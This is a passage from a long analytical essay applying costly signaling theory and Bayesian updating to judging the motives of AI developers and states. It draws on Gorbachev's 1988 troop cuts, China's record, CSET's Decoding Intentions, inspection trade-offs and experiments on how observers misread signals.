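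Evaluators can also compare what a developer says in private with what it tells the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research speed as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

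A developer that wanted to postpone scrutiny would have a reason to keep its public estimate just under two. But Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording could have been an honest judgement. The company also gave METR the private version and let the comparison become public, which a developer trying to deceive would have tried to prevent. The episode lowers confidence in how completely Anthropic reports its progress, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic would use a lead.

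Some plans will never be in the files. Brundage worries that a laboratory could show auditors a different model from the one that matters, and proposes rewarding employees anywhere in the world who expose such false claims. Staff may hear what leaders say when no evaluator is in the room, but they can't report a plan that nobody has made yet.

Embedded evaluators could still provide early warning if they are in place when a developer starts to pull ahead. Suppose a greedy developer about to take a large lead would expel them half the time, and a security-seeking one only 5% of the time, perhaps after a leak. An observer who thought the developer 40% likely to be security-seeking should lower that to about 6% on hearing of the expulsion. The warning helps only if the evaluators have the right to announce their expulsion at once and someone outside can act before the lead becomes decisive.

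## Judging states

If a company expels its evaluators, its government can still step in, but nobody has that power over a government. If a state breaks an agreement on AI, only other states can respond, and they may not be able to do much once it has a decisive lead.

States also build AI for their armed forces, and they keep much of that work secret. Patell and Guest note that new American weapons derived from AI might come under Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive projects. For some of these, the defence secretary can leave details out of the usual reports and brief only a few members and staff of the relevant congressional committees, so foreign governments will rarely see those details.

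A foreign observer also has to judge a state's next government, because leaders change. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), an op-ed by Owen Daniels, discussed President Biden's new executive order on AI and stressed the need for clear signals. President Trump revoked the order thirteen months later, though both presidents may have meant what they said.

Foreign observers may also take private companies for an arm of the state, as Chinese military researchers did with DeepMind. CSET found that a commitment is more believable when officials and company leaders send compatible messages, but they often don't. When Anthropic delays a model by six weeks after the Pentagon has signed up eight other companies, a Chinese analyst has good reason to judge the United States by the Pentagon's actions.

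### Gorbachev's unilateral cuts

On 7 December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, without asking the West for anything in return. Kydd tested his theory on Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. The National Security Archive (2018) has published documents from both governments that show what each side was thinking.

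Soviet planners at first wanted mutual cuts. In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, suggested that a one-sided step, such as a large cut in tanks, would impress Europeans and speed up talks with the next American president. The US government, busy with an election, then left several Soviet proposals unanswered, and in late October Gorbachev decided to act alone. He told the Politburo on 3 November but, with his defence minister in the room, avoided giving numbers.

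At the same meeting he refused to publish the military budget. He said the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that if the world found out, his new foreign policy would "go to hell". Secrecy of this kind is weak evidence of greed, because here a leader who was trying hard to reassure others hid a fact that would have made his country look aggressive.

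The speech surprised the Americans. Two weeks earlier their intelligence agencies had predicted that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts. They had also warned that it might reorganise its units to fight better and call this a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, was testifying to senators while Gorbachev spoke. He said if his office had predicted such a cut a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy".

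American analysts then split. Some thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered. Others thought he had redefined Soviet interests for good. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, was a sceptic and opposed an early summit because he feared that good feeling would weaken the West. President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev that he would need "a little time to review the issues", and the two didn't meet again for a year.

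The sceptics had a reasonable case, because a greedy leader who had run out of money might have made cuts too. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of eligible recruits anyway, and that it would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) later complained that scholars had written dozens of complex accounts of the ideas behind Soviet policy but only a few thin accounts of the economic pressures.

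But Gorbachev could have cut other forces. The Heritage Foundation had asked whether he would send home combat troops or construction workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, he promised to withdraw and disband six of the 14 tank divisions that independent experts counted in Eastern Europe. That was more than 40% of the tank divisions there, but only 10% of the Soviet troops. A government that only wanted to save money could have kept the tanks, which it would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe. In the same speech, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988), he also announced cuts along the Chinese border, so he wasn't just moving forces from one front to another.

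In an October 1989 memorandum, the US National Intelligence Council (1989) reported that the Soviets really were withdrawing forces, but were also restructuring what remained into a smaller, more modern and more effective force, so officials could cite the memorandum whether or not they trusted Gorbachev.

Kydd argues that Gorbachev won trust only when he took steps that gave up military advantage, such as leaving Afghanistan and pulling troops out of Eastern Europe. These withdrawals fit the theory well, because a Soviet Union that planned to attack would have lost more from them than one that wanted only security. It is less clear that the American response showed trust. In May 1989 Bush proposed that both alliances cut their conventional forces, but by then Gorbachev had announced further reductions and was winning over the European public. Bush wanted to regain the lead in the negotiations,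 and he might have made the same offer to a Soviet leader he distrusted.

Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev titled his chapter on 1989 "The Lost Year". The National Security Archive agrees with him and concludes that the analysts who saw a lasting change were right. They were right about Gorbachev, but many Soviet officers resented the cuts and how he had forced them through, and in August 1991 hard-liners tried to overthrow him. An American who trusted Gorbachev completely could still have worried about who would command the remaining tanks.

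UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, studied Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing and two other unilateral initiatives. It notes that such steps often meet scepticism and usually lack joint monitoring, but that governments can take them quickly and may use them to restart stalled talks. In another case, Bush ordered the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and Gorbachev reciprocated almost at once. By then, each leader had nearly three years of evidence about the other.

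### China's cooperation in the early 2000s

Gorbachev gave up forces his country already had. China in the early 2000s, Yoder's main example of a rising state, mostly just refrained from challenges it was not yet strong enough to make.

Washington saw that China worked within American-led institutions but kept fairly illiberal economic policies and was reluctant to contribute to global public goods. China might have been waiting to overturn the system, or it might have been relying on the Americans to maintain a system it liked. Yoder, in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals*, describes how experts divided over this same record. Optimists thought the cooperation was sincere and treated hostile acts as exceptions, while pessimists thought the cooperation was a pretense.

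Suppose a security-seeking China would have cooperated 95% of the time in those years, and a greedy but patient one 85%. An American who began 50% confident that China was security-seeking should have ended at about 53%. A greedy China that had decided to wait would have cooperated every year for the same reason, so later years added almost nothing to the evidence from the first. Treating ten years of cooperation as independent evidence would wrongly raise the figure to 75%.

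The United States hedged by competing with China in ways short of war. Yoder doesn't describe how China's government saw this, but a security-seeking government could have learned that good conduct hadn't won it much trust, and a greedy one that good conduct had kept the opposition mild while its economy grew.

China later moved from a policy of "hide capabilities and bide time" to one of "striving for achievement", and became much more open about its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea. This seems to prove the pessimists right, but Yoder thinks bargaining could also explain it. Once two governments assume they are rivals, they start to bargain, and each can gain by exaggerating how much it wants and how hard it would fight for it. China may therefore look greedier now than it is, just as it may once have looked more peaceful than it was. He thinks China's motives are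 still quite unclear, even though most of the American foreign policy establishment has made up its mind.

A state with a fast-growing AI programme is closer to China's position than to Gorbachev's. To offer others the kind of evidence Gorbachev gave, it would have to give up something it already has, such as chips or military systems.

### The Georgetown study and what followed

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, an early attempt to apply costly signaling theory to AI. Its three case studies cover how major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons, how the US government promotes "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and how companies release large language models. The study sorts possible signals by Quek's four kinds of cost. The last column below, which is not from CSET, applies the test from earlier sections.

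| Kind of cost | Some of CSET's examples | Would a greedy state lose more? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | Only if somebody would punish a breach |
| Sunk costs | Licensing rules for algorithms, testing facilities | No |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | Not from the expense, but perhaps from what inspectors find |
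| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on standards | Hardly, since both types benefit |

CSET was mainly trying to help governments avoid wars that begin by mistake, and several of these measures would do that even if they revealed nothing about motive. It cites as a precedent the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, which both greedy and security-seeking governments would want.

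The study's most useful warning is that governments send signals they didn't intend. For example, American talk of democratic AI shows a commitment to certain values, but it can also offend partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a government has to choose whether to reveal an AI capability, how to reveal it, and through which channel. It recommends rehearsing such signals in exercises with rivals as well as allies.

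American signals about military AI were already mixed. The Belfer Center at Harvard credits the Pentagon with unusual openness for publishing its rules on autonomous weapons while other countries kept theirs secret. But the Pentagon was also promoting a plan to field such weapons in large numbers, and said it wanted China's leaders to think about the risks of aggression every day. A Chinese planner could reasonably have given more weight to the size of the planned deployment than to the published rules.

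In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "low-hanging fruit", since leaders are unlikely to hand that decision to a computer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to do so than elected ones, and that China's command rules already reserve the decision for one man. One precedent against this view is Perimeter, a Soviet system that could launch missiles semi-automatically. Still, greedy and security-seeking states would both have made this agreement, so neither country learned much about the other from it.

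Smaller promises might reveal more about a state's motives. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed rules for drones and uncrewed ships, including zones closed to armed ones and a way to warn others when an operator loses control of one. It thought the United States could benefit from adopting them even if China refused. A state would be giving something up if it kept its armed drones out of waters where they would help it intimidate its neighbours, and its rivals could see whether it kept them out.

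### What the United States could do to bind itself

Patell and Guest propose several ways for the United States to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Most of the measures would restrain a greedy government without revealing whether it was greedy.

#### Sovereignty rules in model specifications

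A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States has promised, in the UN Charter and elsewhere, to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could have developers write that promise into the specifications of American models and train the models to follow it. The government could also limit access to any model without the rule, audit whoever removed it, and make changes to the specification in public. Those procedures would constrain the government slightly, because breaking the promise would take more work and cause more embarrassment.

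Like a company's safety budget, the money spent on making models obedient would be weak evidence of motive, mainly because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. A foreign government would therefore also need to know that nobody had altered the published model.

#### Limits on war powers

Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. This would also tie the president's hands, because a president who ignored the law would suffer more political damage and members of Congress would have a chance to object beforehand.

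It is hard to word a war powers law so that it covers AI-enabled strikes. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Presidents have also found ways around the existing law. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 weren't "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. For covert action, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. Congress would have to close those gaps too, and it hasn't passed any of the broader war powers bills that Patell and Guest examine.

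Even a perfect law would help only if Congress were less greedy than the president. If most voters and legislators wanted to exploit a lead, consulting them would not prevent it.

#### Chips held abroad

The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This arrangement is a form of escrow, so it is a reducible cost. Chips make a better deposit than cash because the United States can keep using them while they are held, so it never needs them back. If the deposit were cash, the United States could behave until it was repaid and attack the next day.

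A state with a decisive lead might take back the chips it deposited. Suppose a greedy government would gain 100 from dominating others and has an even chance of recovering the chips before the host can destroy them. The deposit would then deter it only if the chips were worth at least 200 to it. Their value falls as newer chips come out, so the United States would have to keep adding to the deposit, and a government that was preparing to break its word could stop adding to it.

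Patell and Guest also consider a version without a host, in which key American assets would lock or shut down automatically if sensors detected a first strike. But a false alarm could disable the American armed forces, and an enemy would have a strong reason to cause one. The nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic rule. If a party complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

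#### Weapons that cannot strike first

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only after they detect an attack. They would have a foreclosure guarantee built into them. The nearest existing example is the electronic lock on a nuclear weapon, though it only prevents unauthorised officers from using the weapon and doesn't restrain the government.

Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons. The hardest problem is deception. An owner who wanted to strike first could feed the weapons false evidence of an attack, while an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would push for trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself when it crosses into a named country, would be easier to agree on,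 because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

All such measures can backfire by revealing what a state is working on. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted strict rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have such weapons.

### Inspection and secrecy

American intelligence could count Soviet tank divisions without Moscow's help, but it would have much more trouble confirming that China had deleted a model, or that a data centre was training a medical system rather than a military one. For that it would need inspectors, who would also learn things besides whether China was cheating.

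Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states reach so few arms control agreements. As Yoder summarises them, enforcing an agreement takes enough transparency to reveal each side's vulnerabilities, including those of a state that means to comply.

Two security-seeking states could fail to reach a deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the payoff tables at the start, mutual restraint was worth 2 to each state and a general race was worth 0. Suppose each state will rely on a deal only if inspectors would catch cheating at least 60% of the time.

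| Kind of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from exposed secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 0.5 | Too weak to rely on |
| Thorough | 80% | 2.5 | Costs more than the deal is worth |
| Thorough, with secrets protected | 80% | 1 | Each side gains 1 |

Without the method in the last row, both states would refuse inspections, though neither would be greedy. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of motive, but it becomes better evidence once there is a method that protects secrets well.

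In the 1980s, each superpower had trouble telling whether the other was greedy or seeking security. Gorbachev made large concessions on verification to get the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the next round of talks, the US Navy refused on-site checks of its submarine-launched cruise missiles, which was one reason the agreement was delayed. The Soviets would have been wrong to infer from this refusal that the Navy was planning a war.

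The conflict between inspection and secrecy is probably worse for AI than for tanks. An inspector who learns how a rival trains its models may be able to help copy the method, whereas looking inside a tank isn't enough to build one from memory.

Patell and Guest draw on surveys of AI verification by Baker and colleagues (2025) and Harack and colleagues (2025). A state would have to prove that its known systems can't or won't help it dominate others, and that it has no secret ones. The tools for checking known systems are still at an early stage. Ruling out secret systems is harder because it requires proving a negative, and it might require tracking most of the country's large-scale computing power.

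Other researchers want to build the limits into the chips. In a scheme called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a device attached to each chip would enforce agreed rules about what the chip may do. In principle, inspectors could then check the devices instead of reading the code. Petrie and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the technology might take several more years to develop. If powerful AI arrives before then, states will have to choose between the first two rows of the table. A government that pays for this research now makes a cheap but useful gesture, because it will have one fewer excuse for refusing inspection later.

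### What Washington and Beijing could infer now

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) sets the American and Chinese leaders' stated aims side by side. President Trump promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", while President Xi called for "complete self-reliance" and "mastery across all core AI technologies". Xi's goal fits a security-seeker slightly better, because a country can be self-reliant without anyone else losing, whereas only one can lead. But a greedy state that was behind and short of foreign chips would also start with self-reliance, because it couldn't safely reveal its aims while others could cut off its supplies.

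Beijing has watched American policy on military AI change quickly. Under Biden, the Pentagon issued guidelines for responsible use, and the State Department got more than 50 countries to endorse a declaration on the subject. Breaking Defense (2025) observed that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely avoided the subject. By April 2026 the defence secretary wanted the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

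Speed alone is weak evidence of a state's motives, since an America that was only afraid of China would hurry too. Beijing could learn more from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the department tried to remove a contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons and then punished the company for refusing. A security-seeking government might have done this because it didn't want a supplier dictating its defence policy. But such a government could have put the same limit into its own rules at the same time, to avoid some of the alarm abroad. If Washington didn't do this, Beijing should trust it a little less.

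Washington has less evidence to judge by. China's assertiveness in the South China Sea and over Taiwan could come from aims limited to those disputes, and Yoder quotes the China scholar Alastair Iain Johnston's warning against generalising from the maritime disputes to the whole of Chinese foreign policy. China's agreement on nuclear weapons is weak evidence because it was so easy to make. If China has detailed rules for its autonomous weapons, publishing them would be a modest step that the United States has already taken, and continued silence would count mildly against China.

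Each government could also do something that its rival would find harder to dismiss. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. Such a law wouldn't prove that the United States was security-seeking, and China would still struggle to check whether the Pentagon obeyed it, but a new president couldn't immediately revoke it.

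## How observers misread signals

A law that limits the use of AI weapons can reassure a rival only if the rival's officials draw the right conclusion from it. The calculations so far assume that observers change their trust by the right amount after each action. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do this.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes paid people to play Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations from 321 players, nearly all undergraduates, over 18 sessions. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and secretly made each one security-seeking or greedy. Both knew the chance that the other was security-seeking, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round's stakes (α in the earlier section) were set at one of six levels, from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. In the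 second round, two security-seekers who both held back got $1 each, while a security-seeker who held back alone got nothing. Between rounds, each player guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

Restraint became stronger evidence of security-seeking as the stakes rose, which is the direction Kydd's theory predicts. Security-seekers made less than 60% of the restrained first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half of all players were security-seeking, the likelihood ratio of restraint rose from below 1.5 to between 5 and 6. Players also trusted a restrained partner more when restraint had been riskier. But fewer security-seekers showed restraint at the highest stakes, so pairs of them ended up cooperating most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd also predicts.

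But they cooperated far less often than he predicts. In theory, two security-seekers should always have held back in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

| Trust | Prediction for two security-seekers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Both always hold back in round two if α is 0.8 or 1 | They failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time when α was between 0.4 and 1 |
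| 2/3 | Both always hold back in round two, whatever α is | Both held back 54% of the time at best |

This counts against Kydd's optimism about low trust, at least as a prediction about real people. His algebra is still correct, but players who misjudge each other even slightly can miss the narrow range of stakes that separates the types.

Only some players assumed the worst, so the results don't prove the offensive realists right either. In games where a security-seeker would have done better to hold back in the first round, 43% raced. With trust at two in three and α at 0.6, for example, holding back earned 91 cents on average and racing only 65. The players who raced were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner hold back, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among those who had held back, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the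 time rather than 79%. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait some people have, not a logical response to the situation. If so, the same gesture by an AI developer might reassure some foreign ministers but not others.

Students playing for about a dollar can't show how a president would react when a mistake might end the country's independence. Fear of ruin could make leaders more suspicious than students, or experience could make them better judges. The students also had an easier task, because they knew the exact odds and payoffs, which nobody knows about an AI company. Yoder and Haynes think officials may behave more rationally than the students did, which would make the shortfall in cooperation smaller in real life. But Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that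 scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

### Observers who have already made up their minds

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and allow inspections in return for relief from sanctions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments that used the deal to study how Americans' general beliefs affected their interpretation of a costly signal. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals left the public more divided.

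Suppose two officials learn that a rival has deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors. Beforehand, one gave the rival a 60% chance of being security-seeking, and the other gave it 20%. If both think a security-seeking rival was three times as likely as a greedy one to delete the model (a likelihood ratio of 3), their estimates rise to about 82% and 43%. But if the more sceptical official decides that the deletion was probably a trick and uses a ratio of 1.1, his estimate rises only to about 22%, and the gap between the two officials grows from 40 points to 60.

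The sceptic might have a good reason for his low ratio, such as a report that somebody had copied the model first. But if his only reason is that he distrusts the rival, he has counted his distrust twice, once in his starting estimate and again in how he read the evidence.

Political experience may not prevent this. Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the members thought a state was. But how much they believed the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

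Committees may misread signals more than individuals do. In a later experiment by Kertzer and other colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed it less when they received new information. Both experiments were about whether a state would stand firm in a dispute, so people might respond differently to reassurance. If they respond the same way, a national security council that has judged a developer to be greedy will be harder to reassure than any one of its members.

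### Signals and leaders in nuclear disputes

Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, looked at how governments behaved outside the laboratory. He studied countries that had the plants needed to make fuel for nuclear bombs but had not openly tested one, from 1945 to 2000. The same plants can supply power stations, so other governments had to guess at the motive, much as they do with AI. He asked whether three signals affected how often neighbours and major powers threatened or used force against such a country:

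- a public promise by its leaders to build a bomb
- ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of its members to do without nuclear weapons
- large investments in nuclear power, which give a country a peaceful reason to make the fuel

In a simple comparison, all three signals seemed to matter. Countries that had promised to build a bomb became targets about twice as often as others, and members of the treaty about 40% less often. But once Fuhrmann allowed for past disputes, distance, military strength, type of government and several other factors, none of the signals had a statistically significant effect. The leader's background did have a significant effect, with countries led by a former rebel 67% more likely to become targets.

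These results are weaker evidence against costly signals than they seem. By Fuhrmann's figures, the treaty's effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% cut in the odds of a dispute to a 60% increase, so he can't rule out the 40% reduction in the simple comparison. He also had to use disputes to measure indirectly what governments believed, and a government might trust a neighbour's nuclear promises but still threaten it over a border.

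Judging a country by its leader can be reasonable, because former rebels tend to be more aggressive in office. Observers of AI companies can also consider a founder's past, as long as they count it only once, in their starting estimate, and then look at what the company does.

Fuhrmann found that among established rivals, neither the signals nor the leader's background had a significant effect. This is his most discouraging result for Washington and Beijing, but it comes from only 855 of his 9,857 observations, so it may reflect a shortage of data as much as rivals' unwillingness to change their minds.

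### Seeing every safety act as marketing

None of these researchers studied AI companies, but polls show that many Americans already doubt the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In the survey, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and a third weren't sure.

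Amodei called this attitude a "crisis of trust" in August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026). He thinks ordinary people always suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". But some of the distrust is about competence. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that Americans rated AI scientists below other scientists mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences.

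Observers can reasonably suspect that a pause is marketing, but if they read a pause as publicity and the absence of one as greed, nothing could disprove their suspicion. This violates Bayes' rule. For example, an observer might think there is a 40% chance that a company is security-seeking and a 60% chance that it will publish an embarrassing test result. If the company's silence would lower the first estimate to 25%, publication must raise it to 50%, because the average of the two updated estimates, weighted by the chances of silence and publication, must equal the original 40%.

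Observers can guard against misreading signals by writing down in advance what would raise their trust in a developer, and by roughly how much. Mowshowitz did part of this when he promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. An observer who still wants to call an act marketing should check whether the publicity was worth what the developer gave up. Publicity is a poor explanation for giving up half of a three-month lead, though it easily explains a press release.

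### Trusting one's own side

People in a conflict tend to think that their own side acts out of love for its members, and the other side out of hatred. The psychologists Waytz, Young and Ginges identified this bias in 2014, and Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found it again in two studies of 1,276 American Democrats and Republicans. On a scale from −6, for pure hatred, to 6, for pure love, people rated their own party's motives about 2.8 points above the other party's in the first study and 2.5 in the second. Those who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's. (The threat may not have caused the low opinion, since people who already think a party is hateful will feel threatened by it.)

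An AI company's staff, investors and compatriots are all partisan observers of it. An American official may accept that Amodei wants "robust military superiority" for democracies only to protect them, but be alarmed by the same phrase from the head of a Chinese laboratory. Customers may be partisan too. In an August poll of 1,000 American adults by Just Capital (2026), 29% of daily AI users wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18% of all respondents. But daily users may know more about AI, or may have liked the industry before they started using its products.

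A simple safeguard is to judge the action before learning who did it. A colleague can describe it without names, keeping the facts that affect how much the developer gave up, such as the size of its lead, what the law already required and whether anyone could check. The observer then chooses a likelihood ratio. If Anthropic's six-week delay deserves a ratio of 1.5, so does a six-week delay by DeepSeek, given a similar lead and similar evidence that it happened.

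Paying people for accuracy may also help. Waytz, Young and Ginges asked Republicans and Democrats to imagine the other side's perspective, which had no effect, according to MPR News' *Want to solve the world's most heated disagreements?* (2014). When the researchers offered $12 for accuracy, the bias reversed, and people became more likely to attribute the other party's conduct to love of its own members than to hatred. A developer's motive can't be checked directly, but an intelligence agency or an investment firm could reward its analysts for predicting conduct, such as whether Anthropic will start its delayed training run in January or extend the delay.

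### Mistaking a rival's fear for greed

Suppose China builds a group of enormous data centres just after the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports. An American analyst gives China a 40% chance of being security-seeking and thinks a greedy China would have built them 95% of the time. If a security-seeking China, alarmed by the controls, would have built them 90% of the time, the analyst's estimate that China is security-seeking should fall only to about 39%. If the analyst forgets about the controls and assumes 30% instead of 90%, the estimate falls to 17%.

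The developer in the lead may be especially prone to this mistake, even though it seems to have the least to fear. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition and therefore see more threats. Its evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and American documents from the Cold War.

Trying to correct a misreading by seeing things from the rival's side can backfire. When Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this approach on members of the public in China and the United States, it changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. This is possibly because people who imagine how frightened the rival is may conclude that the rival is about to race, and decide to race too. Abbe (2026) also warns of the approach's risks in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other.

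Analysts might misread a rival less often if they first listed everything their own side had done in the past year that would alarm a security-seeking state, then asked how likely each of the rival's actions would have been if it were only responding to that list. Export controls can explain new data centres and a rush to make chips at home. They don't explain using AI to coerce a small neighbour that has no AI programme and had no part in the controls, so that action should count heavily as evidence of greed. Analysts should make the list before looking at the rival's latest move, because someone with enough imagination can attribute almost any action to fear.

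## Weighing the evidence together and acting when the types cannot be told apart

After allowing for their own prejudices and a rival's fears, an observer usually has to base one decision on several pieces of evidence, most of them weak. The observer can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds by each act's likelihood ratio in turn.

In a hypothetical case, a government is deciding whether to hold back alongside a foreign developer, and its trust in the developer starts at 0.30. The developer then spends heavily on safety, pauses training briefly, and gives outside evaluators wide access to its staff and records.

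| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Safety spending | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Short pause | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Wide outside access | 3 | 2.12 | 0.68 |

With the payoffs from the tables at the start, the government should cooperate if the probability that the developer is security-seeking is above 0.50, provided security-seekers always hold back. The spending and the pause don't change what the government should do, but adding the access does. The access ratio doesn't need to be exactly 3, because any ratio above about 1.4 would have been enough at that point.

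Weak evidence can still matter near the threshold. If security-seekers hold back only four times in five, the government needs a trust of 0.625. Access alone would raise trust only to 0.56, so the government would also need the pause, which would bring trust to 0.66. Bad news can also matter. If a greedy developer is ten times as likely as a security-seeking one to expel its evaluators, an expulsion would cut trust from 0.68 to about 0.18.

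### One motive behind several acts

Ratios can be multiplied only if the acts are independent, meaning that among developers of the same type, those that do one are no likelier to do the next. If nine small gestures with a ratio of 1.1 each are independent, their combined ratio is 2.36, just above the 2.33 needed to raise trust from 0.30 to 0.50. A share sale can break this condition by giving a company a reason to make all nine gestures.

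Suppose half of the developers of each type are about to sell shares. Each of these has a 90% chance of raising its safety budget, a 90% chance of pausing and a 90% chance of publishing a promise. When no sale is coming, a security-seeking developer takes each of these actions 60% of the time and a greedy one 10%. On average, a security-seeking developer takes each action 75% of the time and a greedy one 50%, a ratio of 1.5.

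Security-seekers do all three acts about 47% of the time and greedy developers about 37%, so an observer who sees all three should use a ratio of 1.3 and raise trust from 0.30 to only 0.36. Multiplying the three separate ratios of 1.5 would give about 3.4 and wrongly raise trust to 0.59. One act alone would raise it to 0.39. All three are weaker evidence than one because together they make it more likely that a share sale explains them. If the observer knows about the sale, the ratio is 1 and trust shouldn't change.

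*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants counted related signals twice, which made their beliefs swing too far. News coverage adds to the problem because ten articles can report the same pause. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

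An observer can reduce the error by grouping acts that share a likely cause and counting each group roughly once. Anthropic promised access for evaluators and called for a slowdown in the months before its listing, so those two acts belong in the same group. If the evaluators still have access a year after the listing, that will be better evidence than the promise.

### What each mistake costs

An observer can trust a developer that turns out to be greedy, or oppose one that was security-seeking. Call the loss from the first mistake G and the loss from the second S. Cooperation pays if trust, t, is high enough that t × S exceeds (1 − t) × G, which means

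t > G / (G + S)

| Situation | G | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff tables at the start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A greedy winner would dominate the observer permanently | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| The same, but inspectors would catch most cheating in time | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A needless race would be a disaster, on Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 1 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Permanent domination and a disastrous race are both possible | 10 | 8 | 0.56 |

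In the invented case, trust ended at 0.68. That meets the threshold in every row except the second, where the government would need evidence with a combined ratio of about 23. The three acts had a combined ratio of just under 5. Inspectors who catch cheating early lower the threshold to 0.67, even if they learn nothing about motive, because they reduce the harm from misplaced trust.

Two officials may therefore disagree about whether to cooperate even if they trust the developer equally. If both put their trust at 0.41, the one who mostly fears domination will want to race, while the one who mostly fears a needless race will want to hold back. More evidence about the developer's motive may not settle their disagreement.

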